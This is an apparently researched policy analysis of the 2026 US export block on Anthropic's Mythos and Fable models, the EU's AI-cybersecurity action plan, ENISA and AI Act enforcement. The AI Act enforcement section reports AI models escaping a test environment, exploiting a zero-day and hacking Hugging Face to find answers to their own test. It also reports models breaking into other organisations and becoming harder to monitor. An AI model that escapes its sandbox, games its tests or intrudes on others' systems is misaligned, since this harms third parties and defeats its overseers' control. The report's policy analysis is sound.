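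Some people suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic because of a grudge. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. But the department lifted the order within three weeks, and the government later asked OpenAI to hold back a model too, both of which count against this explanation.

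The block also worked against its stated purpose, which was to give the government time to secure its systems. Government testers had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing to look for flaws in those systems, and according to the official Defense One cites, they lost access. Some NSA analysts also lost access to Mythos 5. The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic had no way to tell them from Americans, so it had to cut off the testers too.

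### Who kept access, and what ENISA was told

The shutdown did not reach every version of Mythos. The letter covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing had access to Mythos Preview, an older model. Some kept that access, as the network company Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos confirmed to Bloomberg, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Others were more cautious than the letter required. The bank JPMorgan Chase, for example, cut off its staff in Hong Kong, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*.

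ENISA fared worse. The Next Web and Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order*, both relying on Bloomberg, reported that ENISA learned "on Friday" that it would not get access after all, but neither gave a date. The Friday was probably 12 June, the day of the letter, because The Next Web's article appeared on the morning of Friday 19 June, which would have left very little time for ENISA to hear the news and for both outlets to report it that day. The letter arrived at 23:21 Brussels time, so word would have reached ENISA around midnight or later.

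heise online counts ENISA among the Glasswing participants that lost access. But the agency had not yet had active access, so what it lost was an offer.

The order does not fully explain why ENISA did not have access. Anthropic had made the offer at the end of May, before Mythos 5 came out, and the letter did not prevent it from giving a foreign agency Mythos Preview. Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg. It may have intended to give ENISA the newer model, or it may have thought it unwise to give a foreign public body access during a dispute about foreign access. The Next Web saw a pattern of American firms keeping access while a European agency was shut out, but two confirmed firms are weak evidence of a pattern.

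On 14 June the European Commission said that it was studying the practical consequences and that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). Some Europeans saw the order as a "kill switch" in American hands. Théodore Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have been a legitimate or a disproportionate response to a security concern, but was not a deliberate move against Europe. The letter's wording supports this, since it treated a French hospital and a Russian intelligence service alike.

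### How the block ended

Anthropic and the government talked daily for two weeks. On Friday 26 June, Lutnick wrote that there had been "significant progress" and that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The Commerce Department had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that the model would reach the wrong users (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). It dropped the licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Tristan Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

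The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Yet the executive order of 2 June was meant to avoid any need for approval.

In return, Anthropic introduced a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to tell the government quickly about serious bypasses, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of bypasses. The scale would rate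 how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's own account, the bypass in Amazon's report would score low on at least the first of these.

The underlying model had not changed since 12 June, and on 1 July anyone could use it again. If officials had feared that Fable 5's safeguards would eventually fail, a fix for one technique did not remove that danger. The larger change was in how closely Anthropic would work with the government before its next release.

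Bove's description of the outcome as a return to the situation before the block is right for Fable 5 but not for Mythos 5. On 30 June Anthropic said it had restored Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government on access for other domestic and international partners. Foreign partners still had to wait, although no licence requirement remained. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing the model (The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). The US government may not have caused the whole delay, because ENISA and Anthropic had not settled the terms of secure access before the block either.

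### GPT-5.6 and the power of a request

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved. Shakeel Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI did this because the government had asked it to. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July.

The request had no legal force, so OpenAI could have refused it, whereas Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it ignored the letter. A request can also be much more precise. OpenAI agreed on a list of customers before the release, so it did not have to check anyone's nationality or withdraw a product from people who already relied on it. The arrangement lasted 13 days and resembled the executive order's early access for trusted partners. It did less practical damage than the export order.

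OpenAI's cooperation may not have been fully voluntary, since it had just seen Anthropic refuse a similar request and have two models blocked as a result. At the July hearing, a congressman asked how the government could get the next company to cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global). A company that receives such a request has to assume that refusing may lead to an export order.

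For organisations outside the United States, a request can be harder to deal with than an export control. An export control comes with a procedure. Anthropic could have applied for a licence to supply ENISA, and Legion Legaltech had an order it could challenge in court. A European hospital or agency that was not on the list for GPT-5.6 had no licence to apply for, and neither OpenAI nor the US government had to explain why it was left out.

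## 7 July 2026: what the Commission adopted and what force it has

Henna Virkkunen presented the action plan to the European Parliament in Strasbourg on the day the Commission adopted it. The Commission describes the plan as "an initial and targeted response". It promises to assess progress regularly and adapt the actions where necessary, but sets no date for a first review.

### The nine key actions

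| Key action | Responsible | Date | New or existing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. EU capacity to evaluate AI models, including for cybersecurity | Commission | 2027 | New |
| 2. Blueprint for structured access | Commission, with ENISA | Q4 2026 | New |
| 3. Secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity work | ENISA and Joint Research Centre | Q4 2026 | Partly new, may upgrade an existing platform |
| 4. Guidance on AI-powered threats and on using AI safely | ENISA, with other EU bodies | From Q3 2026 | Extends ENISA's advisory work |
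| 5. Vulnerability management fit for AI | Commission, Member States, ENISA, industry | From Q3 2026 | Extends existing databases and policies |
| 6. Pilot campaign to secure critical open source software | ENISA, with many partners | Q4 2026 | New pilot under a June 2026 strategy |
| 7. Grand Challenge, a competition to build AI that helps repair vulnerabilities | Commission, with ENISA and the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre | Q4 2026 | New |
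| 8. Computing power for cyber defence at the EU's AI Factories | Commission and Member States | None | Extends the AI Factories |
| 9. Training modules on AI for security staff | Commission, Member States, industry | Q4 2026 | Extends the Cybersecurity Skills Academy |

Only the evaluation capacity, the Blueprint and the Grand Challenge are entirely new. Four of the other measures add AI to existing Commission or ENISA work. The plan is therefore less ambitious than a list of nine measures makes it look, but the 2026 dates are more realistic because existing programmes already have staff and budgets.

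The end of 2026 is the deadline for finishing the Blueprint and the testing platform, but only the launch date for the open source campaign and the Grand Challenge. For the training modules, it could be either. The Commission wrote that it would work "to develop" them, while a list of milestones from the European Outdoor Group, a trade association, has the Commission only starting to develop them by then. The same list gives the AI Factories a start "as of 2026", although the plan itself has no date for them.

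The two actions for the third quarter are the hardest to check. The Commission dates ENISA's guidance "as of Q3 2026", which sets a start date but no deadline, so ENISA could meet it with a single advisory. A summary by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a policy group, instead lists the guidance as due "by Q3 2026". For vulnerability management, the Commission promises only that four parties "will cooperate in view of making" current practices fit for AI, so nobody can tell when they will have finished.

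The Commission does not specify funding for any of the nine key actions. The €200 million it mentions for research on AI and cybersecurity comes from existing programmes. The Commission also makes several undated promises outside the key actions, including a study of whether European countries could buy access to models jointly and a working group on the risks of frontier models in defence.

### What a communication can do without a new law

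On 7 July Virkkunen told reporters that no new legislation would accompany the plan and that the Commission would concentrate on enforcing existing rules (The Record, *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*; Tar, 2026, *EU cybersecurity, AI action plan focuses on implementation, not new legislation*). She had taken this position since at least May, when she told the Parliament that current law already provided the necessary tools but that the Commission was prepared to consider doing more if needed.

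The best argument for a communication is speed. The Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act, the law that governs ENISA, in January 2026. The full Parliament is due to vote on it 14 months later, in March 2027, according to the provisional timetable in *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework* (Tar and Newman, 2026). If the length of cyber task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it grows about eightfold in that time. At that rate, a law written for the models of July 2026 would apply to much more capable ones by the time it took effect.

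The Commission still has four ways to act without a law. One is to invite organisations to compete for money that the Parliament and the Council have already approved, which is how it plans to create the evaluation capacity. Organisations that win funding sign an agreement with binding conditions, but no organisation has to apply.

The Commission can also direct its own departments. It has decided that the Joint Research Centre will work on the testing platform, and no government or company has to agree first.

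Guidance, the third tool, can matter more than its legal status suggests. The Commission says the Blueprint will not introduce new obligations for providers, but wants it to support the Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code already gives staged access to a model as an example of a safety measure. A provider that follows the Blueprint could therefore cite it when explaining its safeguards against misuse to the AI Office.

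This helps the Commission much more with safety than with access. A provider can meet its duty to limit a model's risks by withholding the model from Europeans altogether, and the plan does not oblige it to supply a European hospital or agency. The Commission can offer clear criteria and a single procedure in the hope that providers will find them convenient.

Finally, the Commission can ask national governments to act, which the plan does in wording of varying strength. Countries are "strongly encouraged" to use the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private security firms, to scan for vulnerabilities. They "should" update their policies on disclosing vulnerabilities. They "must" put NIS2 into national law and consider advanced AI when supervising critical operators. Even "must" has no legal force of its own here, and while the Commission can take a country to the EU's Court of Justice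 for failing to carry out a directive such as NIS2, it can't do so for ignoring an action plan.

Much therefore depends on whether the Commission can persuade the governments. It was due to present the plan to the Council's working party on cyber issues on 9 July, two days after adopting it, according to an agenda from the Council of the EU (2026). A second presentation, this time with ENISA, was on the agenda for 20 July (Council of the EU's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2026)).

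### Whether the US block caused the plan

The dates show that the plan did not originate as Europe's response to the export block, although it appeared 25 days after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic.

In a debate in early May, members of the European Parliament were already calling EU rules inadequate, and the Austrian member Anna Stürgkh asked for "clear action" and "clear rules" (Agence Europe, *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*). On 18 May her group, the liberal Renew Europe, called for a dedicated EU strategy on AI and cybersecurity (Beaudouin, 2026, *Renew Plenary Priorities*). Three other groups, from the centre-right to the left, joined the call the next day. Virkkunen replied that she would present "a list of actions" in the coming weeks (Agence Europe, *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*).

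Drafting must have been under way by 8 June, four days before the block. The clearest evidence is a notice published that day, in which the European Commission (2026) welcomed a G7 declaration and mentioned that it "is working on an action plan on AI and cybersecurity". The notice does not show when the drafting began.

The block could still have changed the plan's contents. The Commission wants the Blueprint to include measures for cases in which "a provider or a third-country authority" restricts or withdraws a model. Before June, Europeans had complained about a company choosing who got access. A foreign government cutting off a model already in use was a new problem, and the Commission probably would not have mentioned a "third-country authority" without the events of 12 June. The Record also links this clause to the American restrictions.

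The Commission's warning about AI systems "that others can suddenly switch off" is weaker evidence. It fits the block well, but European politicians had worried about dependence on American technology long before it. In the May debate, the Finnish member Aura Salla wanted Europe to deal with US companies on the basis of reciprocity rather than "dangerous dependencies". The Commission also published a package of measures on technological sovereignty on 3 June, before Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were released.

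The notice of 8 June describes a plan to help countries and companies deal with the risks of AI and to strengthen Europe's own capabilities, which roughly matches the second and third pillars. It does not mention access to foreign models, a central part of the first pillar. The Commission may have given access more weight after the block, but the evidence is one sentence in a notice about something else, and Commission officials had been asking Anthropic for access since May.

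Virkkunen did not mention the block in her prepared statement on 7 July (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). She based her case on cost, saying that a major vulnerability can sell for over €1 million on the grey market, whereas AI needs only computing power to find one. The plan does not name the United States, Anthropic or Mythos either. These omissions prove little, since the Commission was still negotiating for access and had good reason to be polite.

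The Commission had been a little less guarded in June. It objected to discrimination against partners and saw the block as another example of why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy traces the pressure on the Commission to the launch of Mythos in April and says that the export controls "added urgency". It is probably right to treat the controls as a secondary cause. The Commission would have published a plan in the summer of 2026 without them, though probably not one that prepared for a foreign government withdrawing a model.

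### ENISA's tasks, means and mandate

The Commission gives ENISA a part in six of the nine key actions (numbers 2 to 7), as well as work outside them. The agency is to decide who may use the testing platform, collect the results, speed up work on a list of the most important open source components, and build a catalogue of AI services for repairing them. The Commission also wants it to revise the EU's standard descriptions of cybersecurity jobs and look for ways to exchange threat information with AI companies. The plan mentions no extra staff or money for any of this.

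Six months earlier, the Commission had itself argued that ENISA was not equipped for the work it already had. The revision of the Cybersecurity Act, COM(2026) 11, rests partly on the argument that the agency's functions and resources fall short of what governments, EU institutions and companies need, especially for cooperation during attacks and crises. Digital Watch's *Cybersecurity reform in the EU advances through Spain consultation* summarises the proposal, which would replace the current law of 2019 and make four main changes:

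- ENISA would get a stronger mandate and more resources.
- The EU's system for certifying the security of products and services, which has proved slow and complex, would become broader and simpler.
- The EU would gain its first general framework for security risks in technology supply chains, including a way to exclude high-risk suppliers.
- Companies would report incidents through a more centralised system.

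The reform would take skilled staff as well as more money. Florian Pennings, a senior officer at ENISA, told Tar (2026) in April that it would require more senior technical expertise. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's lawmakers on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, supported the reform but also warned about workforce needs (Digital Watch's *EESC backs revised Cybersecurity Act with warnings on ENISA and supply chains*). Few people can judge what a frontier model is capable of, and AI companies want to hire them too.

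Pennings also said the reform formalises many things ENISA was already doing. If so, the old mandate is less of an obstacle than the shortage of staff. ENISA already advises governments and runs vulnerability databases, so it can issue guidance or help write a blueprint without new powers. Running a secure platform for testing AI on simulated power grids or hospitals is a bigger step.

The rules on high-risk suppliers are holding up the reform. Ministers disagreed about them when they debated the proposal on 9 June, though they broadly supported a stronger ENISA (Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*). The Commission had proposed a power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks, which most people took to be aimed at China. Suppliers with ties to a designated country could have lost access to essential infrastructure.

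In early December, the governments reportedly abandoned this power because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, reports that the EU would assess individual companies instead and could still ban dangerous equipment. The change should make it easier for the governments to agree among themselves, but agreement with the Parliament may be harder because some of its members wanted to name the countries. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member who had called in May for ENISA to become a task force on AI and cybersecurity, criticised the decision.

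The Parliament's industry committee is due to vote in January 2027, and the full Parliament two months later. The Parliament's lead negotiator is Markéta Gregorová, a Czech member of the Greens group (Council of the EU, 2026). In May she urged Europe to obtain access to Mythos "at any cost and as quickly as possible". Even if the vote goes to plan, ENISA will have to meet all its 2026 deadlines under the 2019 law.

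It also began without access to Claude Mythos, the model that had started the debate. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" and said it would intensify the talks (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026). On the day the Commission adopted the plan, Bertuzzi (*Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, 2026) wrote that ENISA had gained restricted access, probably confusing the offer with actual access.

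### The G7, partner countries and NATO

The plan's last chapter before the conclusion covers international cooperation. It contains no key actions or deadlines, and the only responsible bodies it names are the Commission and "the EU".

In the G7, the Commission wants common standards for evaluating models and a shared understanding of the risks. It also invites the other members to help secure open source software and update how they handle vulnerabilities. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) had already adopted a declaration on related subjects in Paris on 27 May, which the Commission welcomed on 8 June. The declaration covers how AI affects finding and patching vulnerabilities, and supports a standard list of the components inside an AI system. Germany and Italy had led the work on this list.

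At the G7 summit in France in June, held while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline, the leaders had a working lunch with the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*). Talks at the summit also covered a framework for giving "trusted partners" access to advanced models. Such a framework could do more for Europe than the Blueprint, because the US government would be a party to it. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted after the plan's publication that nobody had announced any concrete progress.

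The Commission plans to use its existing dialogues with individual partner countries on digital policy and cybersecurity, with model evaluation among the priorities. The most practical channel is an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, which AISI coordinates and in which the AI Office takes part. AISI had tested Mythos Preview months before ENISA could, so the Commission has much to learn from it. The German Marshall Fund sees another opening in the commitment that the EU and the United States made, as part of a trade agreement, to seek mutual recognition of cybersecurity rules. Mutual recognition would concern the security of products, however, and would not guarantee anyone access to a model.

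The Commission also promises closer exchanges with NATO on frontier AI, partly through a NATO centre of excellence on artificial intelligence that did not yet exist when the Commission wrote the plan. NATO's leaders met in Ankara the same week (I-Com's *Digital, sustainability and health. The Brussels’ weekly agenda in a nutshell* (2026)).

There is little public evidence that any of these commitments had produced results by early December. The Commission had said it would use the G7 working group's autumn meeting to advance its priorities before France handed over the chair. The chair passes in 2027 to the United States, the only G7 government that has blocked European access to a frontier model.

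## Testing models before release: the AI Act and an EU evaluation capacity

The European Commission wants outside evaluators, including some in the EU, to test frontier models before release. Most of the leading evaluators are based outside the EU. Key Action 1 would support an evaluation capacity in Europe, but the demand for testing comes from the AI Act. Since August 2025 the Act has required providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The Commission gained the power to enforce this requirement on 2 August 2026. Lawyers disagree about how much of the Act applies before a model goes on the market.

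### Which models count, and what their providers owe

The AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as one "with systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts.

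Computing power is only a rough guide to hacking ability. A modest general-purpose model with excellent cyber training could fall below the threshold and at first escape the Commission's notice. A model that could do little besides find software flaws would not count as general-purpose, so these rules would not cover it, however dangerous it was.

Article 55 gives providers of models in the category four duties:

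- to test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- to protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack

Cyber misuse counts as a systemic risk because it can spread widely and do serious harm to public safety or the EU market. The Act's preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duties, gives offensive cyber capabilities as an example, including help with "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyber offence alongside risks such as loss of control and chemical or biological incidents. A provider can still release a model that can write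 exploits, but it must show that it has assessed the danger and reduced it enough.

### The Code of Practice step by step

Article 55 does not define "enough". The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out a procedure for meeting the four duties.

Suppose a provider is about to release a model that is good at writing exploits. The provider needs a written framework that defines levels of risk and what the company will do at each. It then identifies the model's risks, always considering four: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. For cyber offence, it mainly considers whether the model would enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by putting them within reach of people who lack the skill. The provider tests the model, works out how an attacker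 could cause harm with it, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be.

The provider compares the result with the level of risk it has defined as acceptable. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards, such as filters or staged access, and assesses the model again. If the risk is still too high, the provider must not release the model. But the provider chooses the acceptable level itself and only has to justify it, so two companies could make opposite decisions about equally capable models and both follow the Code.

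Appendix 3.5 requires qualified, independent outside evaluators to test the model in addition to the provider's own testing, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. The second applies if the provider searched early and found no qualified evaluators, in which case it must treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty. The second exception is the best argument for Key Action 1, because providers can use it more easily when qualified evaluators are scarce.

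The provider must give the AI Office a Model Report explaining the risks, the safeguards and the decision to release by the time the model goes on the market. Measure 7.4 requires the provider to include any available reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office does not approve the report, and the provider does not have to wait for a reply before releasing the model.

After release, the provider keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents. The Code sets deadlines for the first report, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

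OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral were among the first to sign the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. No Chinese developer was among the original signatories in August 2025, which matters more now that a Chinese open-weight model has completed one of AISI's simulated attacks. A company that doesn't sign still has the duties in Article 55 but must show another way that it meets them.

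### The Commission's powers and how it has used them

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office's formal powers escalate from requests for information to evaluations and then to corrective measures.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | Announced use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | To check compliance | More than 30 companies in August, then further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
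| Evaluate a model and demand access to it | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks | None |
| Require safeguards | When an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern | None |
| Require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When necessary and appropriate | None |
| Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | For breaking the rules, or for refusing information, access or a required measure | None |

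The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million and 3% of turnover for larger ones. As Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, a provider risks a fine just for blocking an evaluation. This gives the AI Office a right of access that ENISA did not have when it was waiting for Mythos. But the right exists to check compliance with the AI Act, so the Commission could not use it to get defenders a tool for searching hospital software for vulnerabilities.

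According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office's first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues", and it reserves formal powers for cases in which these fall short. It had held such dialogues with providers for a year before August.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 put pressure on this approach. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, used a zero-day to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. According to The Next Web, they were looking for the answers to their own test. On 31 July Anthropic said that its models had broken into three other organisations during testing. Foo reported for Reuters that the Commission was by then in talks with both companies (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Fortune (2026) reported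 that the EU was also expanding the AI Office.

On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The questions covered how providers secure their models, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as preliminary to a possible formal investigation.

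The Commission's public language then became harsher. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission was still collecting information, asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

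Four months is a short time to complete an investigation, so the lack of fines does not prove that the Commission is timid. The RubyGems case is more worrying. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), OpenAI models escaped from a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and the Commission has admitted that OpenAI never filed the incident report the AI Act requires. A regulator that depends on companies to report their own failures can easily miss them. The Scientific Panel warned in October that many incidents may go unreported.

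Recalls also have limits. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model and is using a different one. A recall would achieve even less for open-weight models, because the Commission cannot retrieve copies that people have downloaded.

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act adopted in 2026, did not change these powers or Article 55. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images, from 2 December 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the original Act gives models released before 2 August 2025 until August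 2027 to comply, but Mythos Preview and its successors are too new to qualify.

### Whether the duties apply before release

The incidents at Hugging Face and the three other organisations happened during testing, so the Commission may have no case if the AI Act does not apply to testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the incidents the first test of how far the rules extend.

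The text of the AI Act offers good support for the view that the Act does not apply to a model before its provider places it on the market. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before that point. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and the preamble says providers' duties should apply "once" their models are on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, considers the exclusion very clear and says the law "never envisaged" agents that escape during testing (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews).

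The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Parts of the text support this reading too. Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. A provider may have to notify the Commission before it has finished training. Under the preamble, providers are also expected to evaluate a model "in particular prior to" its first release, which would make little sense if the duties began on the day of release.

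The two sets of provisions are easiest to reconcile if release triggers the duties but the duties also cover work done before it. On this reading, a provider that puts a model on the European market must have tested it beforehand, and the Commission can penalise the provider if it did not. The Commission would therefore be able to enforce pre-release testing only after release, and would have no power over a model that is never released. The preamble says that the duties should not apply to a model a company uses purely internally, as long as products or services for third parties do not depend on it and it does not affect people's rights.

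This reading is narrower than the Commission's, but it preserves most of what Key Action 1 needs. Providers that want to sell in Europe would still have a reason to hire evaluators before release. However, the narrower reading would not help the AI Office inspect a dangerous model still in the laboratory, when an early warning may be most useful.

According to Bot Mutiny, a Commission official told Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the AI Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official cited Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

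This is sensible policy but a weak reading of the law. The definition of systemic risk includes an effect on the EU market. The exclusion for testing ends when the provider places the model on the market, and a model's breaking out of a test does not do that. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of an AI system, and an accidental break-in hardly resembles one. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market.

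The Commission would have a stronger case if any of the models had already been on sale in the EU, because the exclusion covers only work done before a model goes on sale. The Next Web identifies one of OpenAI's two models as the company's flagship, Sol, whereas Euronews reports that the incidents occurred before the models reached the EU market. The RubyGems case depends on the same point, since OpenAI had to send the Commission a report only if the Act applied to the models it was testing. No court has yet ruled on these questions.

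### What the evaluation capacity would do

Under Key Action 1, the winner of the European Commission's call for proposals, probably a consortium, would test what models can do and how well their safeguards work. It must cover cybersecurity but could also examine other systemic risks, such as misuse in biology. The Commission expects it to produce early warnings and to give providers "a European choice" of outside evaluator. The separate testing platform is for trying out AI in defensive work, not for judging whether a model is safe.

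The Commission specifies in a footnote that the capacity will not be a conformity assessment body. Such a body checks a product against legal requirements and certifies that it may go on sale, as with some medical devices. The AI Act has such a procedure for certain high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models. The evaluation capacity could therefore report that a model writes working exploits despite its safeguards, but it could not stop the release, which would be up to the provider or, where the law allows, the AI Office.

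The evaluation capacity would also have no right of access to models, and providers could choose a British or American evaluator instead. However, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, and a provider that refused them access would risk a fine. The plan does not mention this option. If the Commission appointed the capacity under Article 92, the capacity would become much more powerful, though providers might then be warier of giving it access voluntarily.

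By early December the Commission had not announced a budget for the call and did not appear to have published its text. The timetable is already tight. The EU's research programme, Horizon Europe, aims to sign grant agreements within eight months of the deadline for proposals. If the Commission opened the call under similar rules in January 2027 and gave applicants three months, the winners might not sign until December, and they would still have to hire specialists and build secure facilities.

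Work on an EU evaluation capacity may have started separately from Key Action 1. On 10 November, Woollacott (2026) reported in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* that the French IT company would lead a consortium with a very similar purpose. No public evidence ties the consortium to Key Action 1. The European Commission had already offered Horizon Europe funding for methods of assessing general-purpose models, including for cybersecurity threats, so the consortium could belong to an older programme. Woollacott adds that its work could lead to mandatory technical audits before companies deploy highly capable models in the EU. The action plan does not provide for such audits, and making them a condition of release would require a change to the AI Act.

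The argument for the capacity has grown stronger since July. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the means to check those declarations, such as claims about computing power and test results. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the necessary powers but needs more resources and technical expertise.

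### Who counts as an independent evaluator

The Commission also promised criteria for outside evaluators and has made progress on them. At a workshop on 15 July, eight days after the plan was adopted, the AI Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations. The Commission published its report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, on 21 October.

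The AI Office wants to score evaluators on qualification and independence. Qualified evaluators need to know both the field, such as cybersecurity, and how to test a model for systemic risk. Independent evaluators must be free of the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants generally liked the proposal but asked the AI Office to clarify parts of it, including the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office says the report reflects its current view, which may change.

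An evaluator cannot easily be financially independent of the company whose model it tests if that company pays for the test. Public funding is an obvious alternative, but the Commission has not said whether providers would pay the EU capacity for evaluations. If they did, the capacity could face the same conflict of interest as a private evaluator that providers pay.

The AI Office has also invited experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" (European Commission's *Call for participants*), presumably meaning evaluations by outsiders working inside a provider's organisation. These evaluators could see much more than testers who only send questions to a finished model, but would find it harder to stay free of the provider's operational influence.

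### The British and American institutes

The evaluation capacity would start behind AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. Both get access to models by agreement, and neither can order a company to hand over a model or fine it for refusing.

They have still tested models as capable as Mythos Preview and Fable 5. The AI Office has far stronger formal rights but, by early December, had not announced any evaluations under them.

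Staff numbers are part of the explanation. AISI, founded in 2023, has more than 100 technical staff who can concentrate on research and testing. The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe. Unlike AISI's staff, they also have to supervise providers. CAISI has been much smaller than AISI, but it is close to the companies and has direct access to the rest of the US government.

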